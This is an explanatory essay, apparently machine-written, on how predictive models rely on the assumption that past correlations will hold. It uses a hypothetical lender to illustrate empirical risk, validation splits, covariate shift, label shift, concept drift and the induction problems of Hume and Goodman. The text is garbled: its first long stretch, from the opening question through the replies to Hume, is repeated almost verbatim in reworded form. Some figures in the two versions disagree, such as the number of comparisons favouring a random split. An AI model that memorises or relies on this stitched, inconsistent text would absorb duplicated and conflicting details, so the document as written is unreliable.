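# How algorithms project past correlations onto future data: the stationarity assumption in deployed systems

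## What does a trained model assume about the future?

Banks, employers, hospitals and police forces use predictive models, which are computer programs that estimate from past cases how likely an event is, such as a missed loan payment or a return to hospital. Developers build these models by running a learning algorithm over records of past cases to find correlations between the recorded facts about each case, called features, and its outcome. Users then apply those correlations to people whose outcomes are not yet known. This relies on the stationarity assumption, which is that the joint distribution of features and outcomes, or at least the relationship between them, will be the same in the future as in the training data.

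A feature is a recorded property of a case that a model uses as input, such as age or contract type. The feature space is the set of all combinations of feature values, so two contract types and three age bands give six points. The outcome is the quantity to predict, and its recorded value in a past case is the label. Training means adjusting a model until its predictions fit the labels of past cases. Most of the models discussed here produce a probability, which a decision threshold turns into an action. For example, a lender refuses applicants whose predicted probability of default is above the threshold and lends to the rest.

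A hypothetical lender has files on 1,000 past borrowers, uses a single feature to predict default, and refuses anyone whose predicted default rate is above 10%.

| Contract | Past borrowers | Defaulted | Default rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary | 400 | 100 | 25% | Refuse |
| Permanent | 600 | 30 | 5% | Lend |

### Where the past stands in for the future

The usual training method is empirical risk minimisation. The developer chooses a loss, a number that grows as a prediction gets worse, and the algorithm searches a family of candidate models for the one with the lowest average loss over the past cases. Suppose the loss is squared error, with default counted as 1 and repayment as 0. If the model predicts p for every temporary worker, each of the 100 who defaulted adds (1 − p)² to the total loss and each of the 300 who repaid adds p². The total, 100(1 − p)² + 300p², is smallest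 at p = 100/400, or 25%. The same calculation for permanent workers gives 30/600, or 5%. The best-fitting prediction for each group is its past default rate. The only reason to use contract type is that it lowers the average loss over all 1,000 files to 0.1035, from 0.1131 for a model that ignores contracts and predicts 13% for everyone.

*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, distinguishes this average, called the empirical risk, from the risk, which is the expected loss over the whole population the records were drawn from. A developer can compute only the empirical risk and hopes that it approximates the risk. The lender's files can differ from next year's applicants for two reasons. First, the sample is limited, so the 400 temporary workers may by chance have defaulted more or less often than temporary workers generally do. If the cases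 are independent, the standard error on the 25% is about two percentage points, and more files would shrink it. Second, the files come from an earlier period, and adding more old files would not remove that difference.

The threshold adds a second assumption about the future, that the lender's profits and losses on loans will stay the same. A 10% threshold makes sense if a default costs the lender nine times what a repaid loan earns, because nine good loans then pay for one bad one. If the profit on a good loan halved, the break-even rate would fall to about 5.3%, and permanent workers would only just pass. The lender's decisions can still be right when the predicted probabilities are badly off. With the threshold at 10%, temporary workers' default rate could fall from 25% to 11% and permanent workers' could rise from 5% to 10%, and the lender would still be right to refuse the first group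 and accept the second.

Developers check a model with a held-out test, in which they set aside part of the records before training and measure the model on that part. Our lender might hold back 200 files at random, which would contain on average 80 temporary contracts with 20 defaults and 120 permanent contracts with 6. A good score on them shows that the fitted rates are not just a chance result of the other 800 files. But all 1,000 files come from the same years, so the test cannot reveal a change that came later. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (2025) makes the same criticism of work on factory data and recommends that researchers look for drift before they split at random, or at least test on the latest records.

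The difference between testing on a random split and testing on a time-ordered one varies. Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use*, trained models to predict clicks on 40 million advertising impressions from ten consecutive days. The random split mixed all ten days, while the time-ordered split trained on five days and tested on the days after. For the simplest model, logistic regression, the random split gave an AUC (the probability that the model ranks a random clicked impression above a random unclicked one) of 0.7455, against 0.7320 on the next day's traffic. The calibration error, or average gap between predicted and observed click rates, was 0.0051 in the random test and 0.0092 in the time-ordered one. When Liu moved the training window forward by one day, the AUC advantage vanished, but the difference in calibration error stayed about as large. Part of the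 original AUC advantage may also have come from the random split's 20% larger training set. The random split still tended to give a lower calibration error, doing so in 22 of 24 comparisons with later days, using one set of random seeds.

*Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) describes another case, in which the choice of model depended on whether the data were split at random or by time. It predicted the fuel use of a Canadian Coast Guard ship from readings taken every second. Ten different random splits produced almost identical scores, but a chronological split reversed the ranking of the two families of model, and the tree-based ones did far worse on the test than in training. A random split puts the readings just before and after nearly every test reading into the training set, so the model only has to fill in between conditions it was trained on.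 All ten random splits had this flaw, so their similar scores didn't show that the models could predict later readings.

Testing on the latest records also has limits. In *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* (2026), 75% of the loans in a mortgage data set had records both before and after the date used to split it, so the test still contained loans from the training data. This overlap is harmless if a lender re-scores existing customers every month, but it makes the test misleading if the lender scores new applicants. A chronological test also shows only how a model would have performed through one change that has already happened.

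### Identical draws, stationary processes and stable links

Discussions of stationarity often conflate three conditions of different strength. The strictest is that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each case is drawn from one fixed distribution and gives no information about any other case. Most textbook guarantees assume this condition. For the lender, it means that next year's applicants come from the same distribution as the 1,000 past borrowers, and that one borrower's default gives no information about whether a neighbour will default.

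A stationary process has a fixed distribution, but its cases may depend on one another, as one stock's prices on successive days do. *Stability Bounds for Stationary φ-mixing and β-mixing Processes* (Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2008) defines a sequence Z₁, Z₂, … as stationary if any stretch of it, from Z_t to Z_{t+m}, has the same joint distribution as the stretch k steps later, for every t, m and k. Suppose the lender's 400 temporary workers had only ten employers, and defaults came in clusters when an employer cut staff. The 25% default rate could be exactly right over the long run and wrong in most single months. The lender's data would also be closer to ten independent events than to 400, so the two-point standard error above would be far too small. Mohri and Rostamizadeh remark that researchers do not usually test the i.i.d. assumption or derive it from data. Their own guarantees instead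 require that the dependence between cases fades as the time between them grows.

Dependence can also help a forecaster, though only at short range. *Prospective Learning* (De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) describes a sequence of zeros and ones in which each value repeats the last with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.1, anyone who knows today's value can predict tomorrow's with 90% accuracy by guessing the opposite. In the long run zeros and ones are equally common, and for a date far enough ahead nobody can do better than a coin toss, even though the rule that generates the sequence never changes.

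The weakest condition requires only that the link stay fixed, meaning that for each combination of feature values, the outcome rate is the same in future cases as in past ones. The mix of cases may change. If next year's 1,000 applicants include 700 temporary and 300 permanent workers, and each group keeps its old default rate, lending to all of them would produce 190 defaults, compared with 130 among the past 1,000. Every prediction would still be correct, and so would both decisions, but the lender would refuse 700 people, where the same rule would have refused 400 before. An i.i.d. sequence is always stationary, and a stationary sequence always has a stable link in this average sense, but neither statement holds in reverse. A stable link does not help with feature values that are missing from the past data. If no past borrower was self-employed, the lender has no past default rate to apply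 to self-employed applicants.

Some condition of this sort is unavoidable. Dive into Deep Learning gives the extreme case of a cat-and-dog classifier in a world where every label flips overnight while the pictures stay the same. Nobody who saw only the new pictures could tell that world from one where nothing had changed. Likewise, if temporary workers began to default at 5% and permanent workers at 25%, the lender's application forms would look exactly as before.

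A model can still predict well when data change over time, if the change follows a pattern it can learn. De Silva and colleagues consider a process in which the outcome is 1 with probability 0.2 on odd days and 0.8 on even days. Without the date, the outcomes look like an even mix of 0s and 1s, so a model is wrong half the time, however much data it gets. A model that takes time as an input can learn to alternate its predictions, which lowers its error to 20%, the lowest possible. Loan defaults that rise every January after the holidays would be a similar pattern. De Silva and colleagues prove that a method of this type approaches the best achievable error under certain conditions on the process, and they confirm it on artificial data and on image sets arranged to change on a schedule. They leave open which practical applications would benefit.

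A model that takes the date as an input still assumes that the pattern of change stays fixed. In *Prospective Learning in Retrospect*, Bai, Shuai and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of feeding the date into a neural network. Sine and cosine waves worked best when the task alternated at regular intervals. Powers of time (t, t², t³ and so on) worked best when the task drifted along a straight line, but failed when it alternated. Someone therefore has to guess the form of the change before the model can learn its details, and that guess assumes the data will keep changing in the same way.

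### Hume's bread and Goodman's emeralds

The question of whether anyone can prove that the future will resemble the past is much older than machine learning. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), the philosopher David Hume asked why people expect bread to nourish them tomorrow because it has always done so before. All conclusions from experience, he wrote, rest on "the supposition, that the future will be conformable to the past". He argued that neither logic nor experience could prove this supposition. A purely logical proof would have to show that a change in the course of nature is contradictory, but we can conceive without contradiction of trees that flourish in December and decay in June. An argument from experience would be circular, since every such argument already relies on the supposition. A lender who expects this year's model to hold up because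 the previous two did is making the same circular argument.

Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* sets out Hume's argument in steps and uses the name Uniformity Principle for the supposition that the future will resemble the past. One of the most disputed steps goes from "no argument supports this inference" to "this inference is unjustified", and some commentators think Hume never took it. Hume himself held that custom, not reason, leads us from past experience to expectations about the future.

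Some replies to the problem of induction try to show only that inductive conclusions are probable. Learning theory belongs roughly in this group. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains that a hypothesis from a suitable class that fits enough past points will, with high statistical confidence, predict most future points correctly, provided that those points come from the same distribution. The mathematics is sound, but this condition is the Uniformity Principle again, stated precisely enough that one can quantify how far the world violates it.

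Another reply is that there is no single general principle of induction to defend. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) takes up the philosopher Samir Okasha's suggestion that every induction needs its own local assumption. This leads to a regress, because each local assumption needs support from a further induction with assumptions of its own. Even so, this reply seems to me the useful one for anyone who runs a model.

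## What does a trained model assume about the future?

Banks, employers, hospitals and police forces use predictive models to estimate how likely an event is, such as a missed loan payment or a return to hospital. Developers build these models by running a learning algorithm over records of earlier cases. The algorithm finds correlations between the facts recorded about each case, called features, and what happened afterwards. Users then apply those correlations to people whose outcomes are not yet known. This relies on the stationarity assumption, which is that the joint distribution of features and outcomes, or at least the relationship between them, will be the same in the future as in the training data.

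A feature is a recorded property of a case that a model uses as input, such as age or contract type. The feature space is the set of all combinations of feature values, so two contract types and three age bands give a space of six combinations. The outcome is the quantity to predict, and a label is the outcome recorded for a past case. Training adjusts a model until its predictions fit the labels of past cases. Many such models produce a probability, and a decision threshold turns it into an action. For example, a lender may refuse applicants whose predicted probability of default is above the threshold and lend to the rest.

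A lender might have files on 1,000 past borrowers, use a single feature to predict default, and refuse anyone whose predicted default rate is above 10%.

| Contract | Past borrowers | Defaulted | Default rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary | 400 | 100 | 25% | Refuse |
| Permanent | 600 | 30 | 5% | Lend |

### Where the past stands in for the future

Developers usually train models by empirical risk minimisation. They choose a loss, a number that grows as a prediction gets worse, and the algorithm searches a family of candidate models for the one with the lowest average loss over the past cases. Suppose the loss is squared error, with 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment. If the model predicts p for every temporary worker, each of the 100 defaulters adds (1 − p)² to the total and each of the 300 who repaid adds p². The total, 100(1 − p)² + 300p², is smallest at p = 100/400,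 which is 25%. The same calculation for permanent workers gives 30/600, or 5%. The best-fitting prediction for a group is the group's past default rate. Over all 1,000 files, the average loss is 0.1035, against 0.1131 for a model that ignores contracts and predicts 13% for everyone, and this reduction is the only reason training favours using contract type.

The textbook chapter Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* distinguishes this average, the empirical risk, from the risk, which is the expected loss over the whole population the records came from. A developer can compute only the empirical risk and hopes that it approximates the risk. The lender's files may misrepresent next year's applicants for two reasons. The first is sample size, since the 400 temporary workers may by luck have defaulted more or less often than temporary workers generally do. If the cases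 are independent, the standard error on the 25% is about two percentage points, and more files would reduce it. The second is that default rates may change over time, and adding more old files would not correct for that.

A 10% default threshold makes sense if a default costs the lender nine times what a repaid loan earns, because nine good loans then pay for one bad one. If the profit on a good loan halved, the break-even rate would fall to about 5.3%, and permanent workers, at 5%, would only just pass. The lender's decisions therefore rest on assumptions about next year's profits and losses as well as next year's default rates. But the decisions are less sensitive to changes in default rates than the predicted probabilities are. If the default rate fell from 25% to 11% for temporary workers and rose from 5% to 10% for permanent workers, the probabilities would be badly off, yet the lender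 would still be refusing and accepting the right groups.

Developers check a model with a held-out test, in which they set aside some of the records before training and measure the finished model on them. The lender might hold back 200 files at random, which would contain on average 80 temporary contracts with 20 defaults and 120 permanent contracts with 6. A good score on these files shows that the fitted rates are not peculiar to the other 800. But all 1,000 files come from the same years, so the test cannot reveal a change that came after them. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (2025) raises the same problem for factory data and recommends that researchers look for drift before they split at random, or at least test on the latest records.

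The difference between random and time-ordered test results varies. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use* (Liu, 2026) compares the two for models that predict clicks, using 40 million advertising impressions from ten consecutive days. The random split mixed all ten days, while the time-ordered split trained on five days and tested on the days after. For logistic regression, the simplest model, the AUC (the probability that the model ranks a random clicked impression above a random unclicked one) was 0.7455 on the random split and 0.7320 on the next day's traffic. The calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and observed click rates, was 0.0051 on the random split and 0.0092 on the time-ordered one. When the training window moved forward by one day, the AUC advantage vanished, but the difference in calibration stayed about as large. Part of the original AUC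 advantage may also have come from the random split's 20% larger training set. Across three models, two training windows and four test days, the random split gave the lower calibration error in 20 to 23 of 24 comparisons, depending on the random seed.

*Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) compares two families of models that predict a Canadian Coast Guard ship's fuel use from data recorded every second. Ten different random splits of the data produced almost identical scores. Under a chronological split, the ranking of the two families reversed, and the tree-based models did far worse on the test than in training. A random split puts the readings just before and after nearly every test reading into the training set, so all ten random tests only required the models to fill in between conditions already in the training data.

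Testing on the latest records also has limits. In *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* (2026), splitting a mortgage data set by date left 75% of the loans with records on both sides, so the test set still contained loans from the training data. This overlap is harmless for a lender that re-scores existing customers every month, but misleading for one that scores new customers. Even without it, a chronological test shows only how a model would have handled one change that has already happened.

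### Identical draws, stationary processes and stable links

Writers on the subject often conflate three conditions of different strength. The strictest is that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), which means that every case is drawn from the same fixed distribution and carries no information about any other. For the lender, this means that next year's applicants come from the same distribution as the 1,000 past borrowers, and that one borrower's default doesn't make a neighbour's default more or less likely.

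In a stationary process, the distribution stays fixed but cases may depend on one another, as the prices of one stock on successive days may. Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2008), in *Stability Bounds for Stationary φ-mixing and β-mixing Processes*, define a sequence as stationary if any stretch of it has the same joint distribution as every later stretch of the same length. Suppose the lender's 400 temporary workers had only ten employers between them, and defaults came in clusters when an employer cut staff. The 25% could be exactly right over the long run and wrong in most single months. The lender would also have seen something closer to ten independent events than to 400, so the standard error of two points would be far too small. Mohri and Rostamizadeh remark that the i.i.d. assumption does not come from any test or analysis of the data. Instead of independence, their own guarantees require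 that the dependence between cases fades as the time between them grows.

Dependence can also help a forecaster, but only in the short term. *Prospective Learning* (De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) describes a sequence of zeros and ones in which each value repeats the last with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.1, anyone who knows today's value can predict tomorrow's with 90% accuracy by guessing the opposite. In the long run, zeros and ones are equally common. Even though the rule that generates the sequence never changes, nobody can do better than a coin toss when predicting a value far enough ahead.

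The weakest condition requires only that the link stay fixed, meaning that each combination of feature values has the same outcome rate in future cases as in past ones. The mix of cases may change. If next year's 1,000 applicants include 700 temporary and 300 permanent workers, and each group keeps its old rate, lending to all of them would produce 190 defaults where the past 1,000 produced 130. Every predicted rate would still be correct, and so would both decisions, though the lender would now turn away 700 people. An i.i.d. sequence is always stationary, and a stationary sequence always has a stable link in this average sense, but the reverse isn't always true in either case. A stable link doesn't help with feature values that are absent from the past data. If no past borrower was self-employed, the files contain no default rate for self-employed applicants.

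Some assumption of this sort is unavoidable. Dive into Deep Learning gives the extreme example of a cat and dog classifier when every label flips overnight but the pictures stay the same. Nobody who saw only the new pictures could tell that anything had changed. Likewise, the lender's application forms would look exactly as before if temporary workers began to default at 5% and permanent workers at 25%.

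A model can also make good predictions about a process that changes over time, if the change follows a pattern it can learn. De Silva and colleagues consider a process in which the probability that the outcome is 1 alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 at each step. A model without access to the date sees a half-and-half mixture and errs half the time, however much data it gets. A model that takes time as an input can learn the alternation, which reduces its error to 20%, the lowest possible. Defaults that rise every January after the holidays would be a similar pattern. They prove that a method of this type approaches the best achievable error under certain conditions on the process, and confirm the result on artificial data and on image sets arranged to change on a schedule. It remains an open question which practical applications would benefit.

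A model that takes the date as an input still needs the pattern of change to stay fixed. *Prospective Learning in Retrospect* (Bai, Shuai and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of feeding the date into a neural network. Sine and cosine waves worked best when the task alternated at regular intervals. Powers of time (t, t², t³ and so on) worked best when the task drifted along a straight line, but failed when it alternated. Someone has to guess the form of the change before the model can learn its details, which again means assuming that the future will continue the past.

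### Hume's bread and Goodman's emeralds

The question of whether anyone can prove that the future will resemble the past is much older than machine learning. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked why people expect bread to nourish them tomorrow because it has always done so before. He wrote that all conclusions from experience rest on "the supposition, that the future will be conformable to the past", and argued that neither logic nor experience can prove it. Logic cannot, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction; we can conceive of trees that flourish in December and decay in June. Experience cannot, because every argument from experience already relies on the supposition. A lender who argues that its model will keep working because the last two did is relying on it too.

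Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, lays out Hume's argument in steps and uses the name "Uniformity Principle" for the supposition that the future will resemble the past. One disputed step moves from "no reasoning supports this inference" to "this inference is unjustified", and some commentators think Hume never took it. Hume held that custom, not reason, leads people to infer the future from the past.

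Some replies try to show only that the conclusion is probable, and learning theory roughly belongs with them. As *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains, a hypothesis from a suitable class that fits enough past points will, with high statistical confidence, predict most future points correctly, provided that those points come from the same distribution. The mathematics is sound, but this condition is the Uniformity Principle again, stated precisely enough to measure how far the world violates it.

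Another reply is that every induction needs its own local assumption, rather than one general principle. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) takes up this suggestion from philosophy. It leads to a regress, because each local assumption needs support from a further induction with assumptions of its own. For anyone who runs a model, the benefit of having a specific assumption probably outweighs this problem. A labour economist can dispute the claim that "temporary workers at this bank will default at about last year's rate", and next year's repayments can refute it, but neither is possible with "nature is uniform".

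The American philosopher Nelson Goodman thought that even people willing to trust the past must still decide which of its regularities to project. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* sets out his puzzle, in which a thing is "grue" if someone examines it before some future date t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald that gemmologists have examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, but the second hypothesis implies that any emerald first examined after t will be blue.

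The same construction works on the lender's files. A borrower is "tempanent" if the application arrives before next 1 January and shows a temporary contract, or arrives later and shows a permanent one. All 400 temporary workers on file are tempanent and none of the 600 permanent workers are. The rule "25% for tempanent borrowers, 5% for everyone else" therefore has the same average loss as the original rule, 0.1035, so empirical risk minimisation alone gives no reason to prefer either. No held-out test from the existing files, random or chronological, can separate them, but from 1 January onwards they make opposite decisions.

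The obvious objection to "grue" is that its definition mentions a date. Goodman replied by adding "bleen", for things examined before t and blue, or otherwise green. Speakers who grew up with grue and bleen would have to define green as "examined before t and grue, or not so examined and bleen", so for them the definition of green would mention the date. According to *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* (2019), learning theory handles the puzzle with Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits. That is a sensible working rule, but it has the same problem, since how simple a hypothesis looks depends on the vocabulary. In a working model, the vocabulary is the feature space, which people chose.

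Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. People project "green" and not "grue" because they have projected "green" many times before, and when two hypotheses fit the record equally well, the one with the better-entrenched terms wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a description of how people choose terms, not an ultimate justification. Kahane (1965), in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, argues that it fails as a solution to the puzzle. Entrenchment does explain why a bank would record contract type and never tempanence. But it also lets past practice determine which terms deserve projection, and past practice can be bad. A model could reproduce bad practice even if all its terms were as well entrenched as "green". For example, *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* imagines a hiring model that learns from résumés at a workplace with twenty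 years of bias against women.

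## In what ways can the future differ from the training data?

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution a model learned from and the one it meets in use. Statisticians classify shifts by asking which part of the joint distribution of features and outcomes has moved. For the lender's 1,000 files, that distribution is just four counts, the defaulters and repayers under each contract. With X for the features and Y for the outcome, there are two ways to split it into factors:

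P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

In the first product, P(X) is the mix of applicants by contract, 40% temporary and 60% permanent, and P(Y | X) is the default rate for each contract type, 25% and 5%. In the second product, P(Y) is the overall default rate, 13%, and P(X | Y) is the mix of contracts for each outcome. Of the 130 defaulters, 100 (77%) had temporary contracts, compared with 300 (34%) of the 870 who repaid.

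In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays fixed. In label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays fixed. In concept drift, P(Y | X) changes. The table shows an example of each, with the default rates the lender would see if it lent to everyone.

| | Temporary share of applicants | Default rate, temporary | Default rate, permanent | Overall default rate | AUC of the lender's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
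| Past files | 40% | 25% | 5% | 13% | 0.71 |
| Covariate shift | 60% | 25% | 5% | 17% | 0.67 |
| Label shift | 45.5% | 44% | 11% | 26% | 0.71 |
| Concept drift | 40% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.50 |

AUC, shown in the last column with ties counted as half, is an unreliable check on the predicted rates. It falls under covariate shift even though every predicted rate is still right, and it doesn't change under label shift, which makes every predicted rate wrong. This happens because AUC compares defaulters with repayers, so it depends only on P(X | Y).

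Label shift changes the default rate for each contract, so strictly it is a special case of concept drift. It has its own name because a single number is enough to correct for it. Papers also use these terms differently. The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) records "real drift" as a name for a change in P(Y | X) and "virtual drift" for a change in P(X), while *Towards Computational Performance Engineering for Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection* (2023) applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution. Some definitions of label shift require only that P(Y) changes. Under those definitions, the covariate shift in the table is also a label shift, because the overall default rate rises from 13% to 17%.

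### A different mix of applicants

Suppose temporary contracts rise from 40% to 60% of applications. The overall default rate becomes 0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 5% = 17%, but the learned rates of 25% and 5% are still correct. Covariate shift does harm when a model is too simple to give each group its own rate, because training fits it mainly to the groups that used to be common. A model that ignores contract type would still predict 13% for everyone, although the best single figure for the new mix is 17%.

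Importance weighting corrects this by multiplying the loss on each past case by the future density of its feature values over their past density:

w(x) = p_future(x) / p_past(x)

The formula follows from the first way of splitting the joint distribution. A future case has probability p_future(x) × P(y | x), and a past case has probability p_past(x) × P(y | x). Under covariate shift, P(y | x) is the same in both, so it cancels from their ratio and leaves w(x). The weighted average loss over past files therefore estimates the average loss on future applicants. For the lender, each temporary file gets a weight of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and each permanent file 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. The 100 temporary defaults count as 150 and the 30 permanent ones as 20, which gives the correct 17%. The lender can calculate this from next year's application forms without knowing next year's outcomes.

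With dozens of features, nobody can read the densities off a table. Dive into Deep Learning describes a standard alternative, in which the developer pools equal numbers of old and new cases, trains a classifier to tell them apart, and weights each case by the classifier's odds that it is new. If the classifier cannot tell old from new, the weights are all close to 1.

Weighting would not improve a model with a separate rate for each contract, because it leaves the 25% and 5% rates unchanged. *Dataset Shift*, a lecture by Kellis on machine learning for healthcare, gives the general result. If the link between features and outcome is unchanged, and every feature value that can occur in the future could also occur in the past, a flexible enough method trained on unlimited past data reaches the lowest possible error on the new mix without weighting. Weighting therefore helps mainly when the model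 is simple or there is little data.

Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models*, tested a way to correct for changes in the mix of patients. They used data on 166,394 Swedish heart-attack patients, of whom 351 had a cardiac arrest outside hospital within 90 days of discharge. They compared a model that weighted older records by their similarity to recent ones with a model trained only on recent records and one trained on all records equally. Their main measure was the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread out correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme. With a partial change in the mix of patients and few recent records, the weighted model did best, with a slope of 0.98. With plenty of recent records, the model trained only on those did slightly better than the weighted model, at 0.95 against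 0.92. When the mix had changed completely, these two models performed about the same, presumably because the older records then added little information about the new patients.

Weighting fails when the past data contain no cases of a group, as with the lender's self-employed applicants. Their p_past is zero, so the weight is infinite and there is no file to apply it to. More data of the same kind would not help. Weighting is also risky when the past data contain very few cases. If only one of 1,000 past borrowers was self-employed and 10% of next year's applicants are, that borrower's file gets a weight of 100, and the predictions for a tenth of the applicants depend on whether that one person repaid. Developers often cap the weights to prevent this, which leaves part of the shift uncorrected.

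### A different default rate

Now suppose the overall default rate doubles to 26%, while the mix of contract types among defaulters and among repayers stays the same. Of the next 1,000 applicants, 260 would default. As before, 77% of them, or 200, would be temporary workers, and 60 would be permanent. The 740 who would repay split into about 255 temporary and 485 permanent. The true default rates are 200/455, or 44%, for temporary workers and 60/545, or 11%, for permanent ones, but the model still predicts 25% and 5%.

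Bayes' rule, written in odds, gives the correction:

P(default | x) / P(repay | x) = [P(x | default) / P(x | repay)] × [P(default) / P(repay)]

Label shift leaves the first bracket unchanged and raises the second from 13/87 to 26/74, a factor of about 2.35. The lender can therefore correct every old prediction by multiplying its odds by 2.35. A temporary worker's odds go from 1/3 to 0.78, which is a probability of 44%, and a permanent worker's go from 1/19 to 0.124, which is 11%. Both groups are now above the 10% threshold, so a lender using the corrected model would stop all lending. With the uncorrected model, it would keep lending to permanent workers at a small loss. The default rate doubles in this example, but it can change much more in a real crisis. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (Tan, 2026) reports a sevenfold difference in default rate between the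 American mortgages from a boom used to train its models and the loans from the financial crisis used to test them.

The correction requires the new default rate, which the lender will not observe until the loans have run for some time. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) shows how to estimate it from unlabelled cases. If q is the new default rate, the share of temporary workers among new applicants must equal 0.769q + 0.345(1 − q), because 76.9% of defaulters and 34.5% of repayers have temporary contracts. If 45.5% of new applicants have one, q is about 26%. For features as complex as X-ray images, the method replaces contract type with the category that an existing model predicts. That model can be biased or badly calibrated, as long as its predictions differ enough between the true categories for the equations to have a single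 solution. Epidemiologists had used a similar estimator in 1966.

Credit modellers sometimes use a rougher version of the same idea. *A two-stage model for dealing with temporal degradation of credit scoring* (2014) shifts a scorecard's predictions by the expected change in the default rate. This was the simplest adjustment tested, and it fitted best given the short history available for forecasting.

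Label shift is most plausible when the outcome causes the features. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a pneumonia model trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January the model classes 5% of patients as having it. The true rate is probably higher, since the model was trained on data in which pneumonia was rare. During an outbreak a cough becomes stronger evidence of pneumonia, even though pneumonia causes coughing as often as before. Covariate shift is more plausible when the features cause the outcome. An insecure job contract can lead to a missed loan payment, but the reverse is unlikely, so a lender has little reason to assume label shift.

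The features typical of an outcome can change, as they did with American student loans. *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble* (2025), a post on the New York Federal Reserve's blog Liberty Street Economics, compares the first quarters of 2020 and 2025. The share of borrowers seriously behind or in default was similar, at 14.4% and 13.7%, but the average age of a delinquent borrower rose from 38.6 to 40.4. Some of that rise may reflect an older population of borrowers, but P(X | Y) changed either way.

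### A different link between contract and default

Suppose a new law makes temporary jobs more secure, and the default rate among temporary workers falls to 5%, the same as among permanent workers. The lender's model still predicts 25%, so the lender keeps refusing temporary workers, who make up 400 of every 1,000 applicants. A default loses the lender nine times what a repaid loan earns, so a loan with a 5% default risk earns on average half as much as a repaid one. For every 1,000 applicants, the lender makes the profit of 300 repaid loans by lending to the 600 permanent workers, and misses the profit of another 200 by refusing the 400 temporary workers.

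The methods above cannot correct this error. Weights that depend only on contract type change how much influence the temporary workers' files have, but the default rate in those files remains 25%. A single odds factor that lowered the prediction for temporary workers to 5% would wrongly push the prediction for permanent workers below 1%. The lender needs new outcomes for temporary workers, but it has none because it refuses to lend to them. Its existing loans would show no sign of the error, since permanent workers would default at exactly the predicted 5%.

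### What new applications can reveal before any outcomes arrive

In consumer credit, outcomes take 12 to 36 months to arrive, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026). Until then, the lender has only the application forms. These can show that the share of applicants on temporary contracts has risen from 40% to 60%, but not whether the default rate for each contract type has changed. The forms are therefore consistent with both covariate shift, under which the lender should expect 17% of the new applicants to default, and label shift, under which the equation for q gives 60%.

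*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that even someone who knows the past distribution and the future distribution of features perfectly can work out a model's future accuracy only by adding assumptions that leave a single possible future P(Y | X). The paper also constructs a case in which every classifier's error rate under the covariate-shift assumption differs from its error rate under the label-shift assumption, so a method that estimates the error correctly under one must be wrong under the other.

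Label shift is therefore detectable from inputs only if P(X | Y) is fixed. Lipton and colleagues prove that, under this assumption and with a model whose predictions separate the outcomes, the outcome rate has changed if and only if the distribution of the model's predictions has. The forms can sometimes refute the assumption. Under label shift, the lender's share of temporary workers must lie between 34%, the share among repayers, and 77%, the share among defaulters. A share of 85% in some year would therefore rule the assumption out, while 60% would be consistent with it.

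Methods that use only inputs cannot detect pure concept drift. If P(X) does not change, neither does the distribution of anything computed from X, including the model's own predictions. Solozobov confirmed this on 1.37 million loans from the American platform Lending Club, using four common monitors that track features, scores and the model's confidence. Artificial changes to the features moved the monitors, but artificial changes to the outcomes alone moved none of them in any period. This result was guaranteed, but it shows that stable monitors are little evidence that the link between features and outcomes has held. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) points out that input-only detectors rely on the features and that link changing together. They often do, and then a change in the features is a useful alarm.

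### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

Any of these shifts can happen suddenly, build up slowly or return every year. Some of the most abrupt are changes in how people record a feature or an outcome. In October 2015, American healthcare switched to a new set of diagnostic codes, which increased the number available from about 14,600 to 71,500. Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems*, studied the insurance claims of more than 18 million people a month. In the first month, 99.8% of diagnoses used the new codes. In two widely used systems for grouping codes, the recorded prevalence of about 16% of disease categories jumped or fell by at least 20%.

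The heart attack category rose by 131.5% in one of these systems, which had begun to count a type of heart attack that the other already included. The category did not change meaningfully in the other system. If a model used "recent heart attack" as a feature, more than twice as many patients would suddenly have that feature, including people the category used to leave out. Both P(X) and P(Y | X) could change although nobody's health had changed.

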